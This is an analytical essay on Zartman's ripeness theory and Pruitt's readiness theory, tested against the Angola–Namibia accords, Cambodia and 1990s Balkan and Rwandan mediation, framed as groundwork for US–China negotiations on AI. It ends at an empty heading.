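# Ripeness theory and US–China negotiations on AI

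## What ripeness theory says

Ripeness theory describes when the parties to a conflict become willing to negotiate. I. William Zartman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, developed it from the early 1980s on, largely from his work on African wars, and diplomats and mediators have since adopted its terms. According to the theory, rivals open serious talks when both believe that they cannot win, that continuing does them more harm than they will accept, and that the other side would also look for a settlement. Zartman calls this a ripe moment. He wrote with wars in mind, but his definitions do not require armed conflict, so analysts can apply the same tests to other rivalries, such as the one between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). The two governments held their first talks on AI in 2024.

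### The question of timing

Governments and armies that refuse to negotiate one year sometimes agree to do so the next, often when the terms on offer have hardly changed. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, explains this by timing. He argues that the proposals have usually been available for a long time, and that the parties take them up only after their attempts to get what they want on their own have failed and left them in a damaging position. Most writers on negotiation have focused instead on the substance of the proposals, holding that a conflict ends when the parties find the right compromise or a formula that leaves both sides better off. Zartman agrees that substance matters, but he thinks good proposals get nowhere before the moment is ripe.

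One of his examples comes from Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations official who mediated in El Salvador's civil war. In November 1989 the FMLN guerrillas launched the largest offensive of the war and fought their way into the capital, but failed to dislodge the government. The guerrillas learned that they could not set off a popular uprising, and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them, let alone defeat the guerrillas. De Soto says serious negotiation became possible with that battle, which changed each side's estimate of what more fighting would bring.

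### The stalemate and the way out

The push towards talks comes from what Zartman calls a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock in which neither side expects to win by its own efforts and both suffer more than they are willing to bear. A side that still expects to win by escalating is not in a stalemate, however much it suffers, and a side that can live comfortably with a deadlock has no pressing reason to leave it. The two sides need not suffer equally or for the same reasons; one may be losing soldiers while the other runs out of money.

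Zartman describes the stalemate as a plateau, a situation that continues with no relief in sight. For conflicts that keep changing, he offers a moving version, in which the stronger party loses power as the weaker party gains it, and the change hurts both. A catastrophe adds pressure, whether it has just happened, lies ahead, or was narrowly avoided. Zartman calls this the precipice, and it gives the parties a deadline or shows them how much worse things can get. He does not include a catastrophe in the definition, so a conflict can ripen without one.

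Ripeness theory rests on ordinary cost–benefit reasoning, in which a party on a painful path starts looking for a better one. Zartman describes this change in game-theory terms as a shift in how the parties see their conflict, from a prisoners' dilemma to a game of chicken. In a prisoners' dilemma, each side does better by fighting on, whatever the other does, and conceding alone is the worst result. In chicken, the worst result is that neither side gives way, as when two drivers head straight at each other. A party that sees its conflict as chicken has good reason to arrange for both sides to give way. But it also has some reason to hold out a little longer in the hope that the other gives way first, so the shift does not guarantee talks.

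Parties in a painful stalemate also need a way out to draw them into negotiation. Each side must believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other is willing to look for one. They don't need a specific deal in mind, but each needs some confidence that the other will respond to concessions with its own, which Zartman calls requitement. He considers this sense of a way out easier to detect than the stalemate, because leaders often indicate whether they think they can deal with the other side, especially when they have changed their minds.

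Zartman's original version also required a valid spokesperson, meaning a leader or body able to commit its side to an agreement and make it comply. He later removed this from the definition because it concerns how a party is organised, while the stalemate and the way out are perceptions. He still considers it necessary for productive talks. *The Intelligence Requirement of International Mediation* (Nathan 2013) still lists it as one of three conditions for ripeness, and there is good reason to keep considering it. Stephen Stedman's 1991 study of the settlement that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, which both Zartman and Nathan discuss, found that the people within a party seldom all see a situation the same way. The soldiers' view of the deadlock may be the decisive one. An outside patron may see a stalemate when its client does not, and a new leader may see one where a predecessor in the same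 circumstances saw none.

### What the definition does and does not promise

Whether a moment is ripe depends on how the parties perceive their situation rather than on its measured cost. Zartman holds that no hurting stalemate exists until the parties recognise the impasse, even if outsiders see clear evidence of it, and that flimsy evidence is enough if the parties believe they are stuck. Casualty figures and budgets matter because they make that belief more likely. Ripeness can therefore come early or late in a conflict. In his usual example, the South African negotiations of 1990 to 1994, both sides acted because of a catastrophe they saw coming rather than the number already dead. Because ripeness depends on perception, a mediator may be able to help bring it about by making parties in an objective deadlock feel that they are stuck, though a party may also manage to shut this out.

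In Zartman's first proposition, ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for negotiations to begin. The parties or a mediator must still seize the moment. Some ripe moments pass quickly and others last. Failing to act on one can help to end it, because the parties lose faith in a negotiated solution or regain hope of winning. When a moment looks likely to last, acting on it feels less urgent. Zartman (2001), in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives*, adds that unripeness is no excuse for inaction, since an outsider or a willing party can prepare for the moment or help to bring it about.

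Ripeness theory explains why parties start talks, not how the talks end, so failed talks are no evidence against it. For the later stage, Zartman adds the mutually enticing opportunity, an outcome whose benefits make both sides prefer it to continued conflict. This prospect keeps talks going after pain has started them. His later restatement, *Ripeness revisited*, distinguishes two kinds of deal. An agreeing formula, typically a ceasefire, makes the conflict less painful without addressing its causes. A resolving formula deals with the issues, and it becomes an enticing opportunity when the parties think it serves their needs better than the status quo. Negotiators who are driven only by the stalemate tend to stop at the first thing that relieves the pain, and their agreement lasts until one side thinks it can break the deadlock. Zartman cites Vietnam between 1973 and 1975 as an example.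 During the talks, the parties therefore have to turn the vague sense of a way out that helped start them into terms that both sides want.

Zartman would like to think that an attractive outcome can open talks without a stalemate, but he looked for cases and found few, among them the Madrid peace process on the Middle East in the early 1990s. De Dreu (2014) gives a mutually enticing opportunity the same standing as a hurting stalemate or an impending catastrophe as a reason to start negotiating. They may disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. De Dreu is concerned with the value that negotiation can create, and Zartman with severe conflicts in which both sides have already invested heavily in winning. It is not obvious which set of cases is the better guide for rivals who trade with each other and also compete for military advantage.

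### When pain does not lead to talks

Zartman concedes that pressure can make parties resist harder instead of negotiating. Some of this resistance is perseverance, as people test whether they can break out before they give in. The definition of a stalemate allows for that, because a stalemate begins only where escalation offers no exit. But he admits that the theory does not indicate when a party will stop trying to break out and give in. Pressure also worsens each side's view of its opponent, which then justifies holding on. For the people he calls true believers, suffering is itself a reason to renew the struggle, especially where the surrounding culture honours sacrifice.

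Zartman's main case is the Iranian seizure of American hostages in 1979. The usual explanation for the long delay in releasing them is that, until the 1980 parliamentary election, Iran gained more from holding the hostages than from letting them go. Zartman also presents newer research according to which the pressure on Iran was part of the obstacle. Tehran wanted contrition, and it took each increase in pressure as evidence that Washington had not learned its lesson. The United States was acting on the logic of the hurting stalemate, but Iran saw the pain as justifying its cause.

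The psychological part of this argument is more persuasive than the cultural part. Zartman acknowledges that he has no independent way to identify a true-believer culture, so an analyst can apply the label to whoever has just refused to give in. He also notes that in the 1991 Gulf War, his other example of such defiance, the American side was not interested in negotiating either. He concludes only that ripe moments with such adversaries take longer to find, but that even true believers must eventually meet basic needs such as food. A government that pressures a rival to negotiate still has to consider that the pressure may make the rival care more about not yielding.

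Some deadlocks also do not hurt the parties enough to make them negotiate. *Ripeness revisited* calls this a soft, stable, self-serving stalemate. It leaves the future open and requires no one to make a risky decision. Leaders in that position compare a settlement whose value they can only guess with a status quo they know well, and they often choose the status quo.

If parties negotiate only after a conflict becomes painful, preventive diplomacy has little to work with, and Zartman calls the implications sobering. Anyone who wants to ripen a conflict must let it rise, or push it, until it reaches a stalemate and the stalemate hurts, and then persuade the parties that worse is near. He calls the ripe moment "the godchild of brinkmanship". Because the stalemate is a perception, parties could in principle see one coming and act early. Zartman suggests that the perception tends to arise either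 at low levels of conflict, where problem-solving is fairly easy, or at rather high ones. Early settlement would be better, but he knows of few if any studies of it, and conflicts that end before they become serious are hard to count because they leave few traces. The theory leaves open whether foreseeing a painful stalemate can lead parties to negotiate before they suffer one. This may be the most important question for the US–China rivalry over AI, where the feared catastrophe might be too large to learn from.

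### The charge of circularity

Critics have objected that the theory is true by definition, because it counts a moment as ripe only if talks began. Marieke Kleiboer raised this objection in 1994 and proposed speaking of the parties' "willingness" instead. *Evaluating “Ripeness” and “Hurting Stalemate” in Mediated International Conflicts* (Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner, 2003) cites her alongside Jeffrey Rubin's version: "a ripe moment exists, by definition, when efforts at de-escalation are successful". Such a theory could never be wrong, and it would be useless to a mediator, who has to recognise the moment before the talks.

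Zartman replies that ripeness is distinct from its results, and that researchers can look for it without knowing what came of it. He says they should look for the parties' expressions of pain, impasse and inability to bear further escalation, and relate these to casualties, material costs and other objective signs of stalemate. They should look separately for expressions of a sense that a way out exists. He adds that Kleiboer's "willingness" keeps perception but drops the stalemate that is supposed to cause it. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, the USIP handbook he wrote with de Soto, has mediators assess, before anyone has agreed to talk, whether a stalemate exists.

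The reply is logically sound, because a claim about a necessary condition can be tested. One clear case in which two parties opened serious negotiations while either of them still expected to win, or felt no pain, would count against the theory, though ripe moments that nobody seized would not. The weak point is the word "serious". Zartman notes that parties sometimes talk in order to rest and rearm, or to satisfy an outside power. He excludes such talks, but admits that true and false motives may be impossible to tell apart at the outset. If an analyst dismisses every apparent counterexample as insincere talks, the theory becomes circular again.

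The practical difficulty is larger, I.e. getting at the perceptions at all.

Nathan, who served on the African Union team that mediated between Sudan's government and the Darfur rebels in 2005 and 2006, argues that Zartman underestimates how hard it is to recognize ripeness. A party's threats to escalate or professions of a desire for peace may be only rhetorical moves, and outsiders rarely hear its real deliberations. The Darfur mediators met every few days with ripeness foremost in mind, but could not tell whether the conflict was ripe. They did not know whether the rebels were waiting for international pressure to weaken the government, whether the government thought it could win a cheap war of attrition through its militias, or whether anyone regarded the talks as more than a show for foreigners. Nathan proposes giving United Nations mediation teams a unit for monitoring and analysis.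 *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, a critique based on the Northern Ireland peace process, goes further and argues that both the theory and the information needed to apply it are too subjective to support claims to predict ripeness. Zartman, however, claims only to identify what must be present for productive talks to begin, and says he cannot predict when it will appear.

Schrodt and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by counting events instead of judging what people believed. They used a computer program to code news-agency reports from the Balkans, West Africa and two conflicts involving Israel, totalled acts of conflict and cooperation by month, and looked for patterns that preceded negotiation. The long-term change in violence over a number of months was a better measure of a hurting stalemate than the level of violence. It correlated with the start of negotiations and fell significantly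 after them, though the lags were much longer in the Israeli–Palestinian case. The result is evidence against the view that ripeness exists only in hindsight. But it concerns violence, while Zartman's theory concerns belief, and a rivalry that two states conduct through trade and technology may involve no violence to count.

### Pruitt's readiness theory

The social psychologist Dean Pruitt proposed a revision, called readiness theory, in *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (2005). He keeps Zartman's two conditions but treats them as variables and measures them separately for each party. He therefore assesses how willing each party is to negotiate, rather than whether the pair has reached a certain state, as Zartman does. An analyst can then describe a conflict in which one government is nearly ready and the other barely so, and can follow each over time.

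Readiness has two main components: motivation to end the conflict and optimism that negotiation could produce an acceptable agreement. Motivation grows as a party comes to see that it is not winning, or is losing, and that the conflict brings intolerable burdens or risks. In *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, Pruitt (2015) adds that pressure from powerful third parties is another common source of readiness, and that overwhelming pressure can push even pessimists into talks. He also says that a party needs less readiness for quiet exploration than for formal negotiation.

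According to *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution* (Cantekin, 2016), motivation and optimism are multiplied together, so a party needs at least some of each to negotiate. Suppose, for illustration, that each runs from 0 to 1. A desperate party with no hope of a deal scores 0.9 × 0 = 0 and does not negotiate. A party with 0.5 of each scores 0.25, while one with motivation of 0.9 and optimism of 0.1 scores 0.09. More pain therefore does little to make a party negotiate if it sees no prospect of agreement.

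Pruitt traced the sources of optimism in three conflicts and found that it grew mainly out of secret, informal contacts before the negotiations. Norwegian hosts brought Israeli academics together with officers of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and after five meetings in about four months the Israeli government was hopeful enough to send diplomats. In the South African case, an executive of a British mining company chaired meetings in England over three years between white academics close to the government and officers of the African National Congress. In Northern Ireland, messages passed along a chain of intermediaries for about nine years, and the people at the two ends never met. Each conflict also had at least one other secret channel carrying much the same message, which made the message more believable and provided a backup if one channel failed. Pruitt suspects that the Israeli–Palestinian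 and South African contacts were warmer because each side needed something positive from the other, beyond an end to attacks. The three cases suggest that people can build the belief in a way out some time before governments are prepared to negotiate openly, but because all three succeeded, they cannot show how often such contacts fail.

Pruitt's version also accounts for internal politics. In *Whither Ripeness Theory?* he measures the ripeness of a conflict by the breadth of a "central coalition", the people across the political spectrum on both sides who are ready to negotiate. The better organised or armed the extremists on one side, the broader the coalition that side needs, since it must absorb or neutralise those who would wreck an agreement. The coalition partly serves the same purpose as Zartman's valid spokesperson, but its breadth is a matter of degree, so a leader with a narrow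 coalition may be able to open talks and still lack the support to carry out a treaty.

Pruitt's readiness theory fits cases that Zartman's version handles awkwardly. Schiff (2013) applied it to the war between Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement, which ended with an agreement in 2005. Before the negotiations, both sides' motivation rose significantly, but only the government's optimism rose, and only moderately. The rebels' optimism grew during the talks. Read strictly, Zartman's theory implies that both sides should have seen a way out beforehand. But because readiness theory sets no threshold at which a party becomes ready enough, hardly any single case could refute it. Like Zartman's version, it also explains past peace processes better than it predicts new ones.

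### A worked example

A small decision rule makes the differences easier to see. It is an illustration and not Zartman's own. Suppose a party can accept a settlement worth S to it or carry on the conflict. If it carries on, it believes that it will win a prize V with probability p and otherwise suffer a loss L, and it pays a cost c either way. It prefers to talk if

S ≥ pV − (1 − p)L − c.

Suppose the prize and the loss are each 100, the cost of continuing is 20 and the settlement is worth 10. The right-hand side is then 200p − 120, so a party talks only if it puts its chance of winning at 0.65 or less. If two sides each put their chance at 0.7, continuing looks worth 70 − 30 − 20 = 20 to both, which is more than the settlement, so they fight on. They cannot both be right, since their chances add up to 1.4, but each side acts on its own estimate. If the cost rises from 20 to 40, continuing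 looks worth 0, and both sides prefer the settlement they would have refused before, even though each still puts its chance of winning at 0.7.

The same arithmetic can represent pain that hardens resolve. If the higher cost also leads a party to value victory more, raising V from 100 to 140, fighting on is worth 98 − 30 − 40 = 28, and the party does so more firmly than at the start. S, the value of the settlement, reflects whether the party sees a way out. A party that expects the other side to cheat might value the settlement at −40. At the original cost, it would then talk only if it put its chance of winning at 0.4 or less.

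The rule differs from Zartman's theory in letting a high cost make up for a missing deadlock, and the reverse. At a cost of 90, even a party certain of victory would do as well by settling, since 100 − 90 = 10. At no cost, a party talks if it puts its chance of winning at 0.55 or less. Zartman requires both deadlock and pain. For him, a party sure of winning is not in a stalemate, however high the cost, and a painless deadlock creates no pressure to leave it. The rule is also cruder than his theory because it treats every failure to win as a defeat, although a real deadlock may continue with neither victory nor defeat. An analyst can investigate which view is closer to how governments behave only by recording deadlock and pain separately.

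### Five questions for any case

Zartman's conditions can be written as five questions. The answers have to rest on evidence from before the parties agreed to talk, to avoid the circular reasoning that his critics describe.

1. Is there a deadlock? The evidence lies in what each side could still do on its own to win, and in what happened when it last tried. A lead that one side expects to keep or extend counts against a deadlock.

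2. Does it hurt? In a war the obvious signs are casualties and material costs. In a rivalry without fighting only the costs remain, together with the fear of a catastrophe to come.

3. Do both sides see this? Leaders' statements are some evidence, but a leader may complain of pain in order to win sympathy or deny it in order to look strong. Costly changes of course are harder to fake.

4. Do both see a way out? Each side must think a negotiated solution possible and believe that the other is willing to look for one. Concessions that the other side has repaid are better evidence than expressions of goodwill.

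5. Can each side's leaders commit it? A leader may be entirely sincere and still be unable to bind a legislature, an army, the companies that own the technology in dispute, or a successor.

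## Southern Africa in the 1980s and later tests on other wars

In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed accords requiring Cuban troops to leave Angola and South Africa to leave Namibia. Chester Crocker, the American assistant secretary of state for African affairs, had begun mediating in 1981 and had proposed much the same exchange early on, so the case suits a theory about timing. He later described the turning point in terms of ripeness, and Zartman quotes him as a practitioner who recognised a ripe moment, but other writers think South Africa simply lost.

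### Seven years without a settlement

Two wars overlapped along the border between Angola and Namibia. Angola had become independent from Portugal in 1975. Its left-wing government, led by the MPLA, relied on Cuban troops and Soviet weapons to fight UNITA, a rebel movement. South Africa supported UNITA and sent its own soldiers into Angola. It also governed Namibia, where it fought SWAPO, an independence movement with bases in Angola. A United Nations plan, Security Council Resolution 435, provided for South African withdrawal and elections in Namibia, but South Africa had not carried it out.

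Crocker proposed to solve both problems together, with the Cubans leaving Angola and the South Africans leaving Namibia, an approach diplomats called linkage. Frank Wisner, an American official who worked on it, recalls the reactions in *The Search for Peace in Southern Africa* (2014), which draws on the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's interviews with American diplomats. The South Africans had justified their presence by pointing to foreign aggression, so an offer to remove the foreigners gave them a way out and left them little to object to. The Angolans disliked the proposal because they feared losing Cuban protection while South Africa could still invade, and they doubted that Washington would or could keep its word. The Cubans thought an American success would end their revolutionary mission in Africa.

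After hearing the proposal, the Angolans avoided it for a couple of years, while the Americans tried to reach them through Portugal, Cape Verde and Mozambique. In February 1984 Crocker mediated an agreement between South Africa and Angola at Lusaka, but it did not last. Zartman lists it among deals that suspend violence without giving the parties a future they prefer to the conflict. In the summer of 1985 Congress lifted a ban on covert aid to the Angolan rebel group UNITA, which made Washington its backer. Congress also voted for sanctions on South Africa, which weakened Washington's influence there. The talks broke off in 1986 when the United States began to support UNITA militarily.

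Ripeness theory explains this delay reasonably well. A way out existed in outline, but neither side had given up on winning. The Angolan army and its Soviet advisers attacked UNITA in one dry season after another. According to Wisner, South African military intelligence was convinced that the White House did not support Crocker, so it had a reason to wait.

### The fighting of 1987–88

In ADST's oral history *Assistant Secretary Chester Arthur Crocker* (2011), Crocker describes at length what changed. In August 1987 David Rockefeller's daughter returned from Cuba and reported that Fidel Castro wanted to join the talks. Crocker did not want to give Castro a publicity success for nothing. He told the Angolans that Cuba could join only if it accepted, in principle, the withdrawal of all its troops. They asked in return that the United States stop supporting UNITA, and he refused.

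While they argued about this, the Soviet command in Angola organised another dry-season offensive. It failed badly, and the Angolans lost several brigades' worth of armour. South African forces and UNITA then pushed towards Cuito Cuanavale, a town in the south-east, but stopped short of it after weeks of artillery fire. The Americans learned only later that Castro, in Moscow that November, had offered to send more troops if Cuba ran the war. By the spring of 1988 he had doubled the Cuban force to about 50,000 and moved part of it towards the Namibian border in the south-west.

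In January 1988 the Cubans joined the talks in Luanda and accepted total withdrawal in principle, though only orally and without a date. ADST's introduction to the Wisner interview dates Castro's acceptance to 1986, but Crocker, who was in the room, is the better witness. Little of this showed in public. On 29 January the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) called the negotiations "long-stalled" and reported that the Angolan government said it needed the Cubans to resist South Africa.

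The South Africans first met the Cubans and Angolans together in May, in a small London hotel. Speeches for the record took up most of the plenary session, but the South African and Cuban military chiefs went upstairs with interpreters and talked for two hours. The next round, in Cairo in June, was worse. A member of the Cuban politburo spoke for 45 minutes at a stretch, and two South African ministers answered in kind. *Meeting between the Delegations of Angola, Cuba and the United States* (1988), a Cuban record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows the delegations in session on 24 June. South Africa called up its reserves, and within days the two armies fought near the Calueque dam, just north of the Namibian border. South Africa lost an aircraft or two and a few men, and the Cubans lost equipment on the ground. After two or three days both sides pulled back and did not fight again.

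On 20 July, on Governors Island in New York harbour, the three governments agreed on a page of principles that included Namibian independence under Resolution 435 and the staged, total withdrawal of the Cubans. Africa Portal's *Brief Report No.69* (2023), which reproduces a briefing from that summer, notes that Cuba had never before been party to an agreement in the dispute. In Geneva in August, South Africa proposed that the Cubans leave within about seven months, while Cuba and Angola had offered four years. They could not yet close that gap, but they announced "a de facto cessation of hostilities", as quoted in Time's *Angola Shifts in the Wind*, and set up a joint military commission. After four more frustrating rounds, they agreed in mid-November on a thirty-month withdrawal, with many of the troops leaving early. They signed a protocol in Brazzaville on 13 December, after eight months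 of intermittent negotiation on three continents, according to Associated Press' *Accord Signed for Cuban Pullout in Angola, Namibian Independence* (1988). They signed the final accords in New York on 22 December.

### Who saw the stalemate, and when

Castro seems to have moved first. He sent his message to Washington before the autumn offensive failed, so the defeat cannot be what first interested him in talks, though it does seem to have convinced him that the Soviets were mismanaging the war. Crocker believes that Castro doubled the force to prepare for leaving with honour, and that this was the decision that made the breakthrough possible. He doubts that the South Africans could have settled without it. The war was a heavy burden on Cuba. Carlos Aldana, who led the Cuban delegation on Governors Island, told Crocker over lunch that Angola was as big for Cuba as Vietnam had been for the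 United States. Soldiers were also bringing home diseases that Cuba had not seen before. But Crocker never found out whether Angola's oil money covered Cuba's expenses.

The South Africans came to favor a settlement later, and not all at once. Their commanders decided early in 1988 that Cuito Cuanavale was not worth the casualties. But President P. W. Botha was still warning in March that his troops would stay in Angola until the Cubans left, according to Phambili's *Angola and Namibia* (1988), an article hostile to the South African government. Crocker saw no unified South African view before August, and perhaps not then. Sanctions and isolation were hurting the country, white conscripts disliked serving in border wars, and the air force could not easily replace the planes it lost. Wisner credits Angola's shift to moderates in its government, who had concluded that the Cubans could not end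 the war for them.

These dates are a problem for Zartman, who holds that serious negotiation begins only after both parties see that they are stuck. When the delegations met in London, Crocker thought the parties were in a stalemate but had not fully grasped it. He wanted to convince them of it without saying so, because they would have suspected him of trying to soften them up. By his account, they recognised it only after the June clash, weeks after talks began. One could reply that London and Cairo were not yet serious negotiations, but that reply is open to the charge of circularity. Pruitt's readiness theory fits this case better, since it requires less readiness for exploratory talks than for formal ones.

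It is also unclear how far Crocker's testimony supports the theory independently. In his memoir, which Zartman quotes, he says the situation "ripened" in the second half of 1987, but also that the clashes of June 1988 confirmed the stalemate. Zartman acknowledges that this is a long period for a ripe moment. By the time of the interviews, Crocker had spent years editing books on mediation and was quoting Zartman as the field's leading scholar. He is still the best-placed witness, but he had learned to describe the events in the theory's terms.

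American officials found the Cuban build-up hard to interpret. George Shultz, the secretary of state, asked Crocker why a government that had joined the talks to make peace was doubling its army, and some senior officials took the build-up as proof of bad faith. Crocker suspected that the Cubans wanted to negotiate from strength. But he told ADST that his team did not know until at least July whether the Cubans meant to win or to leave, and that it never had more than a tenth of the intelligence it wanted. An analyst who treated military build-ups as evidence against ripeness would have dismissed Cuba as a negotiating partner just as it was preparing to leave.

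### What the mediator did

Horace Campbell attributes the accords to South Africa's decisive defeat at Cuito Cuanavale, not to Crocker's negotiating. Gleijeses (2013) also regards the battle as a Cuban and Angolan victory and says that South African archives support him. The disagreement is partly about what South Africa wanted. Crocker says its forces meant to pin down the defenders and inflict losses, and never intended to take the town. Brittain, in *Cuba and Southern Africa*, writes that the offensive aimed to capture it and give UNITA a base for attacks on central Angola.

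If South Africa was beaten, it made peace because it had lost, and the case is not one of mutual stalemate. The peace terms do not settle whether it was beaten. Cuba agreed to take every soldier home, which is more than a clear winner would normally concede, but it was giving up positions in another country, while South Africa gave up a territory it had ruled for decades. The military balance Crocker describes does look like a stalemate. The Cubans controlled the air, the South Africans had better artillery, and either army would have exposed its supply lines by advancing too far. South Africa may well have failed at Cuito Cuanavale and still been able to hold Namibia. Zartman's definition of stalemate also includes cases where the stronger side is weakening and the weaker side is gaining strength. It would cover that outcome too, but such a broad definition makes it hard for any battle to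 count as evidence against the theory.

The terms of the deal did not come from the fighting, whoever won it. Linkage came from Crocker, and he obtained Cuba's first commitment to it by making that a condition of joining the talks. At the lunch on Governors Island, Aldana also told him that Cuba would be proud to bring its troops home once Namibia was independent and South African attacks on Angola had stopped. Crocker answered that the South Africans would never believe this from an American, and persuaded him to repeat it to them in the afternoon session. The room went silent, and Neil van Heerden, the head of the South African delegation, said that his president would not believe it either unless he heard it from a Cuban. Pretoria had known the formula for years but lacked evidence that the other side wanted to use it.

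In the autumn the Americans used the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency as a deadline, while trying not to look more eager than the parties. They also promised to monitor the Cuban departures with their own intelligence, because South Africa would not have been satisfied with the UN verification that Angola and Cuba had volunteered to arrange. A mediator can do these things once the parties want to settle. Crocker's government had contributed to the deadlock by supporting UNITA, though he did not produce it at the negotiating table. Wisner thinks this support strengthened the people in Luanda who favoured a deal. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was seeking better relations with the West, and his diplomats attended the rounds from London onwards as unofficial observers. It is impossible to tell from a single case how much each influence contributed.

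Each government could commit its own army, but neither UNITA nor SWAPO took part in the talks, so the settlement depended on their patrons to restrain them. According to Country Studies' *Regional Accord*, South African negotiators still worried in late 1988 that the Cubans might move to a neighbouring country and come back, and SWAPO still worried that South Africa or white Namibians would block the elections. The foreign armies left and Namibia became independent, but the contest between UNITA and the Angolan government continued.

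Zartman advises outsiders in an unripe conflict to do what he calls positioning, an approach he took largely from Crocker. The outsider offers fresh ideas without getting into details too early, establishes a few basic principles, and becomes the channel that the parties cannot do without. Crocker's early years look more useful in that light, since the formula and the contacts were in place by January 1988. No one can say whether the parties would have reached a similar deal without them.

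### A test on Cambodia

Zartman cites studies of conflicts from Zimbabwe to Cyprus that generally found that his idea applied. Amer (2007), in *The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict*, studied a single war outside the regions Zartman had concentrated on and got a much less favourable result. He follows the conflict from Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in December 1978 to the Paris agreements of October 1991, and looks for a hurting stalemate at three levels: among the Cambodian factions, the states of South-East Asia, and the major powers.

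Vietnam withdrew its last troops from Cambodia in September 1989. After that, neither the government it had installed nor the opposition coalition could defeat the other. Amer calls this a stalemate but not a hurting one, because neither side faced outright defeat or found the situation unbearable. In August 1990 the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on a plan for the United Nations to supervise a ceasefire and elections. In September the factions accepted the plan as a basis for settlement, but they could not agree on the details. Between late June and September 1991 they resolved the main disputes and agreed to demobilise 70 percent of their forces.

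The most likely reason for the change lay outside Cambodia. China supported the opposition, Vietnam supported the government, and in 1991 the two states were close to restoring normal relations. The factions therefore had reason to think that their supplies would end. Amer allows that ripeness theory may explain something at the Cambodian level, because the factions possibly saw a hurting stalemate coming. He finds no hurting stalemate at the regional or global level. The outside powers compromised because their priorities had changed and they wanted Cambodia off the agenda while their relations with one another improved.

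How much this damages the theory depends partly on how much pain the theory requires. In the passages Amer quotes, Zartman's descriptions range from parties feeling "uncomfortable" to finding their situation intolerable, and Amer applies the stricter standard. He also has to infer what the factions believed from when they made concessions, which he acknowledges is uncertain. The finding about the major powers is harder to dismiss. They had backed opposite sides for a decade, then settled their differences over Cambodia for the sake of something better. Zartman considers it rare for parties to negotiate for that reason without also being in pain. A defender of the theory could answer that these powers were patrons rather than combatants, and that the war went on until the factions felt under pressure.

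Cambodia also shows that speaking of "both sides" can mislead when each consists of several actors. In *The Hurting Way Out*, Görzig and Hofmann (2016) develop this point from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, arguing that a generous offer can prevent a party from reaching a shared sense of stalemate. Rival factions compete for the benefits of a good deal, those it leaves out try to wreck it, and its generosity suggests that more is available. Their main example is the offer made in 2008 by Ehud Olmert, then Israel's prime minister. The Palestinian president never accepted or rejected it, while Hamas, excluded from the talks, demanded a referendum.

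With a poor offer, they argue, the factions draw together and are more likely to feel the stalemate in common. Their example is the Palestinians' initial acceptance of the 2003 Road Map, an international peace plan that left the hardest issues for later. This is less convincing than their argument about generous offers. They report that the Palestinian leadership felt it had no alternative to the Road Map, so outside pressure could explain the acceptance just as well. When the plan disappointed the Palestinians, they united behind renewed fighting. A few episodes from one conflict can illustrate this mechanism but hardly establish it. Still, the argument is a reason to doubt that a better offer always makes a conflict riper.

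### Forcing the moment

Zartman accepts that a mediator may have to create a deadlock where none exists, for instance by arming one side or attacking the other. He calls this manipulation and warns that it is dangerous because it threatens the mediator's neutrality. One of his examples is NATO's bombing of Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995. The full record of coercion in Bosnia, and in Rwanda and Kosovo in the same decade, is much worse than that example suggests.

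Bosnian Serb forces seized about 70 percent of Bosnia within weeks of the war's outbreak in 1992. They also wanted to overrun several surrounded Muslim enclaves but held back for fear of foreign intervention. Economic sanctions on Yugoslavia, their patron, failed to make them accept a compromise in 1993. From 1994 the United States helped military aid and training reach the Muslims and Croats, and NATO gradually stepped up its air strikes. The Serbs then had less reason for restraint, since the intervention they feared had already begun, and they had a reason to hurry. In July 1995 they took the enclave of Srebrenica and murdered about 8,000 men. By the autumn Muslim and Croat forces, with NATO's help, held more than half the country, and the Serbs agreed to negotiate. The Dayton agreement followed in November.

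Zartman counts the autumn of 1995 in Bosnia as a mutually hurting stalemate, produced by a temporary Serb setback and a Croat advance that could not continue. The Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović, fits this description poorly, because his side was winning and he thought further gains were near. Richard Holbrooke, the American mediator, warned him that to continue would be "shooting craps with your nation's destiny". Izetbegović gave way at Dayton after Washington threatened to withdraw its support. Apparently a strong enough outsider can get an agreement from a party that is neither stuck nor in much pain, by making clear that it won't let that party win.

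In Rwanda, donors and mediators pressed the Hutu-led government to share power with the Tutsi rebels who had invaded in 1990. The agreement of August 1993 promised the rebels half the officers' posts and 40 percent of the enlisted places in a joint army. Many Hutu thought this handed the rebels the country. The United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers, too few and too poorly equipped to stop a massacre. After unknown attackers shot down the president's plane in April 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million Tutsi in about three months. The agreement's terms were at most one cause among several, because the extremists chose genocide, and the assassination and the rebels' new offensive followed the agreement. But the mediators had imposed terms that a well-armed faction thought it could not survive, and had done little to prepare for its reaction.

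Kosovo followed a similar course on a smaller scale. In the autumn of 1998, the threat of NATO bombing made Yugoslavia halt its campaign against Albanian rebels and pull back some of its forces. The mediators asked nothing of the rebels, who reoccupied the ground and resumed their attacks. In February 1999, the United States demanded that Yugoslavia let Kosovo hold a referendum on independence after three years, and threatened to bomb if it refused. Yugoslavia refused, and once the bombing started, its forces killed about 10,000 Albanians and drove some 850,000 out of Kosovo. Yugoslavia gave in after eleven weeks, on terms that no longer included the referendum.

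In all three failures, the outsiders threatened something that one side regarded as vital, that side was able to attack its opponent's civilians, and the outsiders had too few troops on the ground to prevent it. All three conditions were more favorable at Dayton. The Serbs kept a contiguous territory, the Muslims avoided a formal partition, and 60,000 peacekeepers arrived to keep order. Ethnic cleansing had also left fewer enclaves to attack. Because the three dangers appeared together each time, these cases cannot show which matters most, or how often coercion works when only one is present.

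### What carries over to a rivalry without fighting

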